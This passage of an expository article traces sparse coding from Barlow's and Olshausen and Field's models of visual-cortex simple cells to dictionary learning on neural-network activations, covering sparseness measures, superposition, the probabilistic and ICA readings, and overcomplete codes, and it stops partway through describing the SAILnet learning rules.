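# Sparse coding from models of visual cortex to neural network dictionaries

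## What a sparse code is, and the two systems it has been used to describe

Sparse coding describes a signal as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set called a dictionary. The weight on an element for a given input is its coefficient. An algorithm usually learns the dictionary from examples, and the dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than the signal has dimensions. For any one input, almost all the coefficients are zero or close to zero, and the remaining few make up the input's sparse code.

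Neuroscientists developed sparse coding to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to particular stimuli. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, later adopted the mathematics to break the internal activity of language and vision models into parts that a person might understand.

### Simple cells and the structure of natural scenes

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. Many neurons there are hard to excite. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes cells that respond strongly only to a line, edge or grating in one small part of the visual field, and only if its orientation, width and several other properties fall within a fairly narrow range. The pattern of light and dark that drives a visual neuron is its receptive field. The V1 neurons known as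 simple cells respond almost linearly to the image, so multiplying the image by the receptive field point by point and adding up the products roughly predicts the response.

The standard description of a simple cell's receptive field is a Gabor function, a striped pattern that fades out from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + γ²y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes, y runs along them, and λ is their spacing. σ sets how quickly the pattern fades, and γ sets how elongated it is. φ shifts the stripes, which determines whether the centre is a light bar, a dark bar or an edge. The next area, V2, receives much of its input from V1, and some of its neurons respond to combinations of edges such as corners.

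None of this explains why V1 contains these cells and not others. The physiologist Horace Barlow thought that anatomy alone would never answer such questions. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he compared the problem to studying a bird's wing, which is unrewarding until one knows that the wing holds the bird up by accelerating air downwards. He wanted a similar account of what a sensory relay does, and proposed that it reduces redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have nearly the same brightness, so a nerve that signalled each point separately would send mostly redundant information. A good relay recodes the message so that less of it is predictable from the rest.

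By 1972, the emphasis had shifted to the number of active neurons. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow held that sensory systems are organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible while keeping this number to a minimum. This is different from using few neurons in total, and it fits the anatomy better. By Földiák's figures, V1 has about a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres, which would be odd if the goal were to compress the input into fewer neurons.

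Whether images can be described this economically depends on the images. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, point out that a process that generates white noise produces every possible image with equal probability, while natural scenes have strong statistical regularities. David Field showed that these regularities permit a sparse description. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), he measured how peaked the responses of different visual codes were to 55 calibrated natural scenes. He used kurtosis, the average fourth power of a response's distance from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. With 3 subtracted, a bell curve scores 0, and a distribution with most values near zero and a few very large ones scores well above 0. Kurtosis was highest when the code's bandwidth (the range of stripe spacings that each filter passes) matched that of cells in the mammalian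 visual cortex.

Field traced the effect to the phase spectrum of the images. One can write any image as a sum of gratings, each with a strength and a position, or phase, and an edge is a place where gratings of many spacings line up. He suggested that a natural scene is, to a first approximation, a sum of local functions that share one shape at different sizes. Comparing filters chosen in advance can show that cortical bandwidths do better than the other bandwidths tested, but it cannot rule out a better filter that was not tested. Olshausen and Field (1996) addressed this limit in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* by using an algorithm to learn the functions from the images.

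### Local, sparse and dense codes

The word "sparse" describes a middle position on a scale, and a small example shows why that position is useful. The example has 100 units, each either on or off, with a fixed number on at a time. The counts below come from simple combinatorics.

| Code | Units on at a time | Distinct patterns | Average units shared by two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 | 0 |
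| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.25 |
| Dense | 50 | about 10²⁹ | 25 |

In a local code, each item has its own unit. Földiák's example is a computer keyboard without its Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. Learning is very fast because linking an item to an output means strengthening only one connection, and items don't interfere with each other. But 100 units can represent only 100 items, losing a unit means losing its item, and nothing the system learns about one item carries over to others.

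Dense codes, in which about half the units are on, have the opposite faults. Examples are the ASCII code that computers use for characters and the array of light receptors in the retina. Most of a dense code's enormous capacity is useless to an animal, which will never meet 10²⁹ different situations. A downstream neuron needs input from the whole population to decode any of it. The patterns also overlap so heavily that learning about one item alters the response to others.

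Five active units instead of one give 75 million patterns, and two of those patterns usually have no active unit in common. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, add that a single layer of connections is much more likely to be able to learn a required output from a sparse input than from a dense one. A sparse code can also hold several items at once. If five unrelated items appear together and all their units turn on, about 23 of the 100 units are active in the sparse code and about 97 in the dense one. An absent item whose units are all in the active set is what Földiák calls a "ghost". The chance that a given absent item is a ghost is roughly one in 2,000 for the sparse code and one in eight for the dense code.

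In a local code for familiar people and objects, each neuron is a "grandmother cell", which fires for one person or object, such as your grandmother, and nothing else. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, connects the idea with Konorski's "gnostic" cells and with similar proposals by James, Lettvin and Barlow. A sparse code can instead use several neurons to represent one thing, so a code with five of 100 units active is both sparse and distributed. Interpretability papers sometimes equate sparse coding with grandmother cells. In an appendix to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a study of how well people can understand dictionaries learned from vision models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write that the sparse coding hypothesis is often colloquially termed the "Grandmother Cell" theory, and they mistakenly contrast it with distributed coding.

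The evidence they cite for the grandmother cell includes recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, but those recordings do not favour it either. The best-known neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was virtually silent otherwise, but the patients saw only about 100 images. Waydo (2008), in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, analysed 1,425 units from these experiments and concluded that the code is very sparse but probably does not consist of grandmother cells. The magazine Discover reported a similar estimate from Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the recordings: about 0.1 per cent of the region's neurons, or roughly a million cells, respond to any given image, and each cell responds to perhaps a few dozen images.

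These estimates are extrapolated from short experiments and could be too high or too low. Földiák notes that researchers tend to give up on a cell when they find nothing that excites it, so the most selective cells would be the most likely to go unrecorded. The definition of "sparse" does not depend on whether these estimates are right.

The confusion is understandable, because one code can be local at one level and distributed at another. Foldiak and Endres give the example of a scene with several unrelated objects. Each object may have a local or sparse code, while the scene as a whole activates many units. Similarly, a dictionary in which each element stood for exactly one property would be a local code for properties and a sparse code for inputs.

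A code can be sparse without its units standing for anything meaningful. Földiák imagines giving each item a small, randomly chosen set of units. This code could be as sparse as one in which each unit stands for a real aspect of the item, such as a shape or part of a face, but a system could use it only to look up whether a known item was present. With meaningful units, similar items get similar codes, the overlap shows what they have in common, and the system can respond sensibly to an item it has never encountered. Földiák thought that having meaningful units mattered more than the degree of sparseness.

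### Measuring sparseness

With units that are only on or off, one can count. Real neurons fire at graded rates, and these need a formula. Kurtosis suits the filters that Field studied, whose outputs can be positive or negative, but Waydo argues that it is a poor choice for real neurons, whose firing rates cannot fall below zero. It also treats a neuron that is nearly always active and occasionally quiet as no less sparse than its mirror image. The usual alternative, from Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

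a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

The value lies between 0 and 1, and a *low* value means a sparse response. A unit that gives the same response to every input scores 1. Responses that follow an exponential distribution score 0.5. A unit that is on for a fraction t of the inputs and otherwise silent scores t.

Lifetime sparseness takes the averages over many inputs for one unit, so it measures how selective that unit is. Population sparseness takes them over all the units for one input. In this invented table, four units respond to four images.

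| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Lifetime *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Unit B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unit C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Unit D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Population *a* | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | |

The same unit gives most of the response to every image, so the population looks fairly sparse, but no unit is selective at all. Waydo expects something like this from principal component analysis, a standard method that packs as much of the variation in the data as it can into the first few components. If the table's rows and columns are swapped, so that all four units respond with 8 to the first image and with 1 to the rest, every unit is selective but the population is never sparse. To get 0.45 in both directions, each unit must respond with 8 to a different image, with the 8s along the diagonal.

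For on-off units, average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness are always equal, as Foldiak and Endres note, because both are the fraction of entries in the table that are active. With graded responses they can differ. This matters for the evidence from the brain because an experimenter can estimate lifetime sparseness by recording from one neuron, but measuring population sparseness requires recording from a large share of the neurons at the same time. Waydo infers population sparseness from single cells, but has to assume that their responses are independent and follow the same distribution.

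The measure is also sensitive to background activity. A neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second for one image in 20, and is otherwise silent, has *a* = 0.05. Adding a steady background of 1 spike per second to every response raises *a* to 0.57, although the neuron is as selective as before.

### Activation vectors and superposition

This sampling problem does not arise in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit's response to every input. For each input, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activation vector. A language model produces one at every layer for each word or piece of a word. Interpreting the vector by finding what each neuron responds to often fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several kinds of input that seem unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey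 of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds to this definition the causal condition that changing the neuron's activation must also change the model's behaviour with respect to each of the unrelated concepts.

A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature in this sense is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for an input x is approximately a weighted sum,

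h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

where φᵢ is the direction for feature i, αᵢ is its strength for this input, and m is larger than the number of neurons. So many directions cannot all be at right angles. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the activation vector points straight along its direction and there is no doubt which feature it is. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as if nothing were there. The arrangement works as long as few features occur together, which is where sparseness comes in. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since three directions have to share two axes.

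Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, not an established fact about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Finding interpretable directions does not prove it either, because dictionary learning can find them where there is no superposition.

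The weighted sum has the same form as a sparse description of an image, so researchers fit dictionaries to activation vectors, mostly with networks called sparse autoencoders. In the theory of V1, each neuron carries a coefficient, so the neurons *are* the sparse code. In a language model, the neurons instead supply the signal, as the pixels do for an image, and researchers get a sparse code only by training a dictionary on that signal. Földiák's warning about random codes applies here too. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that the elements of a large, sparse, nearly orthogonal dictionary match concepts people would recognise.

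This leaves open which of the assumptions that made sparse coding a reasonable model of natural images still hold for activation vectors. It also leaves open whether the evidence from the brain gives any reason to treat sparse features as the natural unit for analysing a neural network.

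## Olshausen and Field's model of natural images

Field had previously tested filters chosen in advance. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, June 1996), he and Olshausen instead started with random functions and adjusted them until they represented natural images accurately and sparsely. The functions turned into small oriented edges much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

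Olshausen and Field describe simple-cell receptive fields as localized, oriented and bandpass (selective for a limited range of stripe spacings). Several groups had already trained learning algorithms on natural images to find functions with these properties, but they say nobody had produced a set of functions that had all three and could describe any image.

### Why principal components were not enough

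Principal component analysis, then the standard method for learning functions from data, yields orthogonal functions with uncorrelated coefficients. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8 by 8 pixel patches of natural scenes, the 64 components were not localized, and the vast majority did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. The first few looked oriented, but only because they combine a few low spatial frequencies, which account for most of the variance in natural scenes. Images with the same frequency content but randomized phases produced components that looked identical, so the apparent orientation did not come from edges.

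The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. These determine how strongly each grating is present in an image but contain no information about phase, which edges depend on. Olshausen and Field illustrated this in their workshop paper with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated one picture that matched the original's statistics for all pairs of pixels within an 8-pixel radius, and another that matched its statistics for 3 by 3 blocks. Only the second reproduced the short oriented pieces of line.

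Olshausen's lecture notes *Visual Systems* (2001), which include a review he wrote with Eero Simoncelli, give a more general reason. If the statistics of images are the same at every position, sine-wave gratings form a valid set of principal components, whatever the images show. Researchers who had derived cortex-like functions from pairwise statistics had needed extra constraints, such as forcing the functions to be local.

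### The image model and its cost

The model treats an image patch I(x, y) as a sum of basis functions φᵢ(x, y), its dictionary elements, weighted by coefficients aᵢ:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Olshausen and Field chose a linear model because simple cells respond fairly linearly. They did not require the functions to be at right angles.

Olshausen and Field's reason for wanting sparse coefficients goes back to Barlow's idea of reducing redundancy. The entropy of a coefficient measures, in bits, how unpredictable it is. The separate entropies of independent coefficients add up to the entropy of the whole set, called the joint entropy, while those of dependent coefficients add up to more. The joint entropy is fixed if the code keeps all the information in the image, so lowering the separate entropies must then reduce the dependence. Of the several ways to lower them, Olshausen and Field chose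 sparseness because they conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough for any given natural image. They therefore looked for coefficients whose distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. For a given variance, such a distribution has less entropy than a Gaussian, which has the most possible.

The algorithm minimises a cost with two parts:

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

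The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on activity. λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparseness, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

Such penalties favour few nonzero coefficients, as the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) show when σ = 1. The squares in each pair add up to 1, so a penalty on squares would be the same for both. The |x| penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. The log(1 + x²) penalty is log 2, or 0.69, for the first and 2 log 1.5, or 0.81, for the second.

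The preference matters when the dictionary allows several descriptions of the same image. Take images with only two pixels and a dictionary of three basis functions, φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The image (0.71, 0.71) then has infinitely many exact descriptions, including these:

| Coefficients on φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Sum of log(1 + a²) | Sum of log(1 + a²), image ten times stronger |
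|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.46 | 8.5 |

The squared penalty is lowest in the last row, which uses all three functions, and the absolute-value penalty is lowest in the first row, which uses one. Near zero, log(1 + x²) is almost equal to x², so at this strength the logarithmic penalty also favours spreading the activity out. It favours the single function only when the coefficients are large compared with σ, so what counts as "sparse" in this model depends partly on the choice of σ. The logarithmic penalty also leaves unused coefficients close to zero rather than exactly zero, because its slope vanishes there.

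### How the coefficients settle

For each image, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and lets the coefficients slide downhill on E until they stop changing. Each one follows the equation

daᵢ/dt = η [bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)]

where η is a rate constant and S′ is the slope of the penalty. (Strict differentiation puts a factor of 2 on the first two terms, which η and λ can absorb.) The feedforward term bᵢ = Σₓ,ᵧ φᵢ(x, y) I(x, y) measures how well basis function i matches the image. The overlap Cᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ φᵢ(x, y) φⱼ(x, y) measures how well functions i and j match each other. An active unit therefore reduces the input to every unit whose function overlaps with its own, in proportion to the overlap. The last term pushes each coefficient towards zero.

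The two-pixel example shows the effect of the overlap term. With an absolute-value penalty of slope 0.1, if only φ₁ and φ₂ are active at first, a₁ and a₂ settle at 0.61 each. φ₃ matches the image perfectly, so b₃ = 1. The active units subtract 0.86 from that, leaving 0.14, which is more than the penalty's 0.1, so a₃ begins to rise. As it rises, it subtracts 0.71 × a₃ from the input to each of the other two units, until a₁ and a₂ fall to zero and a₃ settles at 0.9. b₁ is still 0.71, but φ₃ now cancels 0.64 of it. The remaining 0.07 is less than the penalty's 0.1, so a₁ stays at zero.

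This is called explaining away, where one active dictionary element removes the need for another that overlaps with it. A bank of fixed filters would respond to the same image with 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so all three units would be active. In the model, a coefficient depends on how well its own function matches the image, and also on which other functions are available and how well they fit.

The first two terms together equal Σₓ,ᵧ φᵢ(x, y) [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)], where Î is the current reconstruction. In this form, each unit filters the part of the image that the code has not yet accounted for. Olshausen and Field note that the dynamics could run in a network with local connections, in which each unit receives feedforward input, inhibition from the other units and self-inhibition.

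Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, credits self-inhibition with weeding out weakly active units. The sparseness penalty log(1 + x²) has slope 2x/(1 + x²), so coefficients of 0.1 and 10 get the same push towards zero, about 0.2. That push is twice the size of the smaller coefficient but only 2 per cent of the larger one, so weak coefficients shrink towards zero while strong ones hardly change.

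### Learning the basis functions

Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm changes the basis functions a little to reduce the error that remains. Averaged over a batch of images, the change is

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η_w ⟨[I(x, y) − Î(x, y)] aᵢ⟩

where η_w is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for the average. If a unit's coefficient is 2 and the reconstruction is too dark by 0.3 at some pixel, that image contributes 0.6 η_w to the unit's weight at that pixel. An inactive unit learns nothing. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the activity at its two ends coincides. Here the activity at one end is the error and at the other the coefficient.

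The penalty does not appear in this rule, but it affects learning through the coefficients. Making them sparse causes errors, and the basis functions change to reduce those errors. Over many images, the algorithm learns functions that allow sparse coefficients with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

Doubling the length of a basis function and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the |x| penalty, so without a constraint the functions would grow indefinitely. Olshausen and Field prevent this with gain control, adapting the length of each basis function over time so that every coefficient keeps the same variance. If a coefficient varies too much, its function gets longer, and smaller coefficients then give the same reconstruction.

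### Artificial images and natural scenes

Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images with known components to check whether it would produce small oriented edges from any input. If it did, its results would reveal nothing about natural images. They used three sets of images, built from pixels that each turned on independently, gratings, and non-orthogonal Gabor functions. Few components were strongly active in any one image. Starting from random functions, the algorithm recovered the components of all three sets. It therefore has no built-in preference for edges and can find sparse components when they exist. Because the artificial images were constructed as sparse sums, the tests do not show that natural images are sparse sums too.

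For the main experiment, they used ten images of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They first filtered the images with

R(f) = f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture.

The factor f whitens the images, meaning it evens out the amplitudes of their spatial frequencies. In natural images these amplitudes fall roughly as 1/f, so without whitening the squared error would depend mostly on the coarsest structure. Whitening also approximates the filtering done by the retina, according to Olshausen's lecture notes. The exponential factor suppresses the highest frequencies, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts. It passes 94 per cent at 100 cycles per picture, 37 per cent at 200 and about 7 per cent at 256, the highest horizontal or vertical frequency the grid can represent.

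They trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 patches from these images, using the penalty log(1 + x²) with λ/σ = 0.14. For each patch, they minimised E with the conjugate gradient method, which is faster than simple descent, and stopped when E changed by less than 1 per cent. They updated the basis functions after every 100 patches. The functions stabilised after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

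The vast majority of the resulting functions were localized, oriented and bandpass, though those with the lowest frequencies were more spread out. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. A unit's receptive field can differ from its basis function because inhibition also affects the response, so Olshausen and Field mapped some of the units as a physiologist would, with single spots at every position. The maps looked very similar to the basis functions. In the workshop paper, where they trained 144 functions on 12 by 12 patches, they note that the mapped fields are somewhat smaller than the basis functions, as one would expect if the penalty makes a unit more selective.

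Training lowered the average entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 bits to 4.0 and raised its kurtosis from 7 to 20, with a squared error of 10 per cent of the image variance. The starting figures are for random basis functions with the same λ/σ, so the sparse search alone produced a kurtosis of 7 and learning raised it to 20. Since sparseness was the objective, these numbers mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

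The shapes of the functions are stronger evidence, because no term in the cost function specifies them. The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (standard deviation 0.5), against about 1.5 for simple cells. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency a learned function passes is on average about 2.1 times the lowest, against about 2.8 times for a cell. The functions' average ratio of length to width was 1.3 (standard deviation 0.5), against about 2 for the cells. Olshausen and Field call these characteristics "reasonably similar". The match is qualitative, since the learned functions are on average stubbier and more narrowly tuned than the cells.

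Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving information and being sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They did not explain direction selectivity or the strongly nonlinear responses of cells at later stages of vision. Olshausen later addressed direction selectivity by applying the model to films. He learned 96 basis functions, each a clip of 8 by 8 pixels and 5 frames that could start at any moment. Most were edges moving in one direction, and those with fine detail tended to move slowly. The coefficients were mostly zero, with brief bursts that Olshausen compares, only qualitatively, to the spikes of real neurons. This version computes each coefficient from future frames as well as past ones, which no neuron could do.

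### The probabilistic reading

The cost function, which looks like an engineering compromise between two unrelated goals, also has a probabilistic interpretation. George Harpur, who had independently developed a virtually identical algorithm with R. W. Prager, pointed this out, and Olshausen worked out this interpretation in a memo the same year.

Suppose that images arise in the following way. Nature draws each coefficient independently from a sparse distribution, adds up the basis functions with those weights, and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_N² to every pixel. The probability of an image given its coefficients, and the probability of the coefficients before one sees any image (the prior), are then

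P(I | a, φ) ∝ exp(−|I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ|² / 2σ_N²)

P(a) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−β S(aᵢ))

where β sets how concentrated the prior is. The product of the two is the joint probability of the image and the coefficients. Its negative logarithm, multiplied by 2σ_N², equals E up to a constant, with λ = 2σ_N²β. Minimising E for an image therefore finds its most probable coefficients. The weight λ is no longer arbitrary either, since noisier images call for more reliance on the prior.

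Each penalty corresponds to a prior on the coefficients. The penalty |x| gives a two-sided exponential, or Laplacian, distribution, and log(1 + x²) gives a Cauchy distribution, which has a peak at zero and very heavy tails. The penalty −exp(−x²) gives a sparse distribution with no standard name. A penalty on squares would give a bell curve. Each prior is factorial, meaning that it is a product with one factor per coefficient, so the coefficients are assumed to be independent.

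Learning becomes a search for the basis functions that make the observed images most probable on average. The probability of an image under a given set of functions is

P(I | φ) = ∫ P(I | a, φ) P(a) da

This integral runs over all possible combinations of coefficients and is intractable. The 1996 algorithm replaces it with the integrand's value at the single best combination. Olshausen argues that this is reasonable if the noise is small, because the largest contribution to the integral then comes from near the peak, and both factors are smooth functions with one maximum each.

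The algorithm needs gain control because of this shortcut, which keeps only the single best value for each coefficient. Keeping a spread of plausible values would add a term to the average cost, equal to the variance of that spread times the squared length of the basis function, and this term would limit the growth of the functions. The 1996 algorithm in effect sets the spread to zero, which removes the term, and Olshausen describes the normalisation that replaces it as "rather ad hoc". When he tried a Gaussian spread while still normalising the functions, preliminary results did not differ significantly, and he reports in his lecture notes that more accurate methods based on sampling gave similar solutions.

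Lewicki and Sejnowski reported in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that the approximation tends to break down when noise is low, which is the case in which Olshausen had justified it, and when the dictionary has many more elements than the data have dimensions. A tall peak may be so narrow that it contributes little to the integral, and the 1996 method does not account for width. They fitted a Gaussian around the peak, which adds a term for its width. Longer basis functions make the peak narrower, so this term also penalizes the runaway growth that gain control has to prevent.

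### The link to independent component analysis

Independent component analysis tries to separate mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. In 1995, Tony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published a version that maximised the information a network's outputs carry about its inputs. Their version had no explicit image model or reconstruction error, but Olshausen showed that it solves the same maximum-likelihood problem as his and Field's model, with a different simplification.

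Assume that there are exactly as many basis functions as pixels, that none is a combination of the others, and that there is no noise. Only one set of coefficients then reproduces an image, namely a = φ⁻¹I, where φ is the matrix with the basis functions as its columns. The intractable integral collapses to a single point, and

log P(I | φ) = log P(φ⁻¹I) + log |det φ⁻¹|

The first term is larger when the coefficients are more probable under the sparse prior. The determinant term keeps the functions from growing, since doubling all of them in n dimensions lowers this term by n log 2. Gradient ascent on this expression gives exactly Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule if the nonlinearity at their network's outputs is the cumulative distribution function of the prior.

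Independent component analysis computes each coefficient by applying a fixed linear filter to the image, without the search and explaining away in Olshausen and Field's model. As a result, it can have no more basis functions than the data has dimensions. Olshausen notes that any extra outputs drop out.

Several forms of independent component analysis, when trained on natural images, learn localized, oriented, bandpass functions that closely resemble those learned by sparse coding. Some of these methods optimize only for independence but still produce sparse outputs. This agreement makes the 1996 result more robust, but it also means that we cannot infer from the shape of the learned functions whether the cortex optimizes for sparseness, independence, or something else that leads to both.

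The coefficients of natural images are not independent under either method. Simoncelli and Olshausen explain in their review that objects in a scene hide one another, whereas the model adds its components together. Two filters' responses to the same image can be uncorrelated while the size of one still predicts how variable the other is. No further linear transformation removes this dependence, but dividing each response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses can. The factorial prior, which assumes independence, is therefore only an approximation, and the learned functions are the best fit under that assumption.

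### Overcomplete codes

The dictionary in the *Nature* experiment had 192 functions for patches of 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete relative to the number of pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) instead count the effective dimensions of the input, which are fewer than the pixels because the filter has removed most of the finest detail.

In his notes, Olshausen describes 200 functions trained on 12 by 12 patches as about twice overcomplete, because the images occupy only about three quarters of the input's dimensions. The table applies the same fraction to the two 1996 experiments, but this is a rough estimate because the filtering and the patch size could change the fraction.

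| Experiment | Pixels | Basis functions | Functions per pixel | Functions per effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* paper, 1996 | 256 | 192 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Workshop paper, 1996 | 144 | 144 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lecture notes, 2001 | 144 | 200 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

By this estimate, the best-known result in the field comes from a code that was just about complete. The method allowed overcomplete codes from the start, but the famous basis functions do not test that ability.

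Olshausen gives two reasons for wanting more functions than dimensions. First, an overcomplete set can cover positions, orientations and spatial frequencies smoothly. Second, there is no reason to expect images to have fewer causes than pixels. The overcomplete case is more realistic for V1, which has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres.

The sparse prior matters most when the dictionary has more functions than the data have dimensions. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then describe an image equally well, as in the two-pixel example, and only the prior distinguishes between them. Lewicki and Sejnowski compared two priors on a 64-sample segment of speech, using a fixed dictionary of 128 waves. The Gaussian prior selects the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which a linear formula can compute, but it needed a far greater number of sizeable coefficients than the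 Laplacian prior. Without noise, the Laplacian solution uses no more elements than the data have dimensions, so it effectively selects a different small subset of the dictionary for each input.

They also tested whether an algorithm can recover an overcomplete dictionary. They mixed three sources, and then four, into two channels. Their method found the correct directions in every case, though it estimated the lengths less precisely. These were tiny problems with very sparse sources. On real speech, whose true components are unknown, a learned dictionary with twice as many elements as dimensions needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. This large gain in efficiency does not show that the learned elements are the true components of speech.

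The main consequence of overcompleteness for neuroscience is that the units' responses can no longer be linear. Olshausen and Field argue that because the basis functions overlap and some are combinations of others, a sparse code uses only those needed for a given image. A unit may stay inactive even though its function matches the image fairly well, because another unit's function matches it better. They suggest that this could explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had observed in simple cells, and that it predicts how neurons should interact when an animal views natural scenes.

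Olshausen plotted the effect for one unit by comparing its coefficient with the response of a linear filter. The coefficient was smaller than the filter response when that response was small, and larger when it was large. Simple cells show a similar curve as contrast increases. Other models add this curve by hand, but in this model it follows from the sparse prior. Olshausen proposed looking for it by measuring a neuron's receptive field with white noise, using it to predict the neuron's responses to natural images, and comparing the prediction with recordings. He cautioned that a fixed nonlinearity at the neuron's output could produce the same curve, and that more complicated experiments would be needed to distinguish this from competition between neurons.

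## Tests of the model against recordings from visual cortex

Olshausen and Field compared their basis functions with simple cells mainly through averages, such as those of bandwidth and the ratio of length to width. A model can match these averages without reproducing the receptive fields of many individual cells, and it can learn the right receptive field shapes even if activity in the cortex is not sparse. Later experiments tested both possibilities.

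### The range of receptive field shapes

In 2002, Dario Ringach published receptive fields from macaque V1 that varied more in shape than the functions the models had learned. He mapped them by reverse correlation, showing a long random sequence of images and averaging those that came just before the neuron's spikes. Some fields were elongated edge detectors and some were Gabor functions with several stripes, but others were small blobs with no clear orientation. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, call these fields globular and note that none of the seminal papers on simple-cell coding had predicted them. Earlier experimenters probably missed such cells, because they searched with bars and gratings, which make a cell without a preferred orientation hard to detect.

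To compare shapes regardless of size, researchers measure the envelope of the best-fitting Gabor function in units of its stripe spacing. With the symbols of the Gabor formula, the two measures are

n_x = σ/λ and n_y = σ/(γλ)

n_x is the envelope's width across the stripes and n_y is its length along them, both measured in stripe spacings. In a field with a light stripe at its centre, the neighbouring dark stripe is half a stripe spacing away. If n_x is 0.5, the envelope has 61 per cent of its full height at the dark stripe, so the field is clearly striped. If n_x is 0.2, it has only 4 per cent, and the field is a single patch.

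Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the missing shapes to the kind of sparseness in the existing models. A penalty such as |x| limits average activity, which they call "soft" sparseness, and it penalizes two coefficients of 0.5 as much as one coefficient of 1. "Hard" sparseness limits the number of active units, so the penalty for two active units is twice that for one, whatever their coefficients. Their network with hard sparseness learned blobs and elongated edge detectors as well as Gabor functions. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, considered it the only sparse coding algorithm until then whose fields agreed quantitatively with those in V1. They also mention a model with four times as many units as pixels that learned the same variety of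 shapes, though without a quantitative comparison.

None of these models shows that a brain could learn such a code. Olshausen and Field's rule uses the error that remains after all the units have contributed, so a synapse following it would need to know the activity and receptive fields of many distant neurons. Zylberberg and colleagues therefore built SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons that learns only from information available at each synapse. Each neuron accumulates input until it reaches a threshold, fires a spike and starts again. Three rules change the network:

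ΔQᵢₖ = η₁ yᵢ (Xₖ − yᵢQᵢₖ)

ΔWᵢⱼ = η₂ (yᵢyⱼ − p²)

Δθᵢ = η₃ (yᵢ − p)

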